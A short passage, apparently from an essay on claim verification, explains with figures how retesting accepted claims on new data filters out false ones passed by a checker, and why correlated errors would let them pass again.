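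For experimental claims, a new test can undo the effect of selection. With 20 versions per claim, the checker in the first table accepted 500 true claims and 91 false ones. If someone tests each accepted claim just once on new data, with the same error rates, about 475 true claims and 1 false one will pass. Agents like Faraday could make such repetitions much cheaper. But if the 91 false claims passed because of a type of error that the new test also misses, all 91 will pass again.
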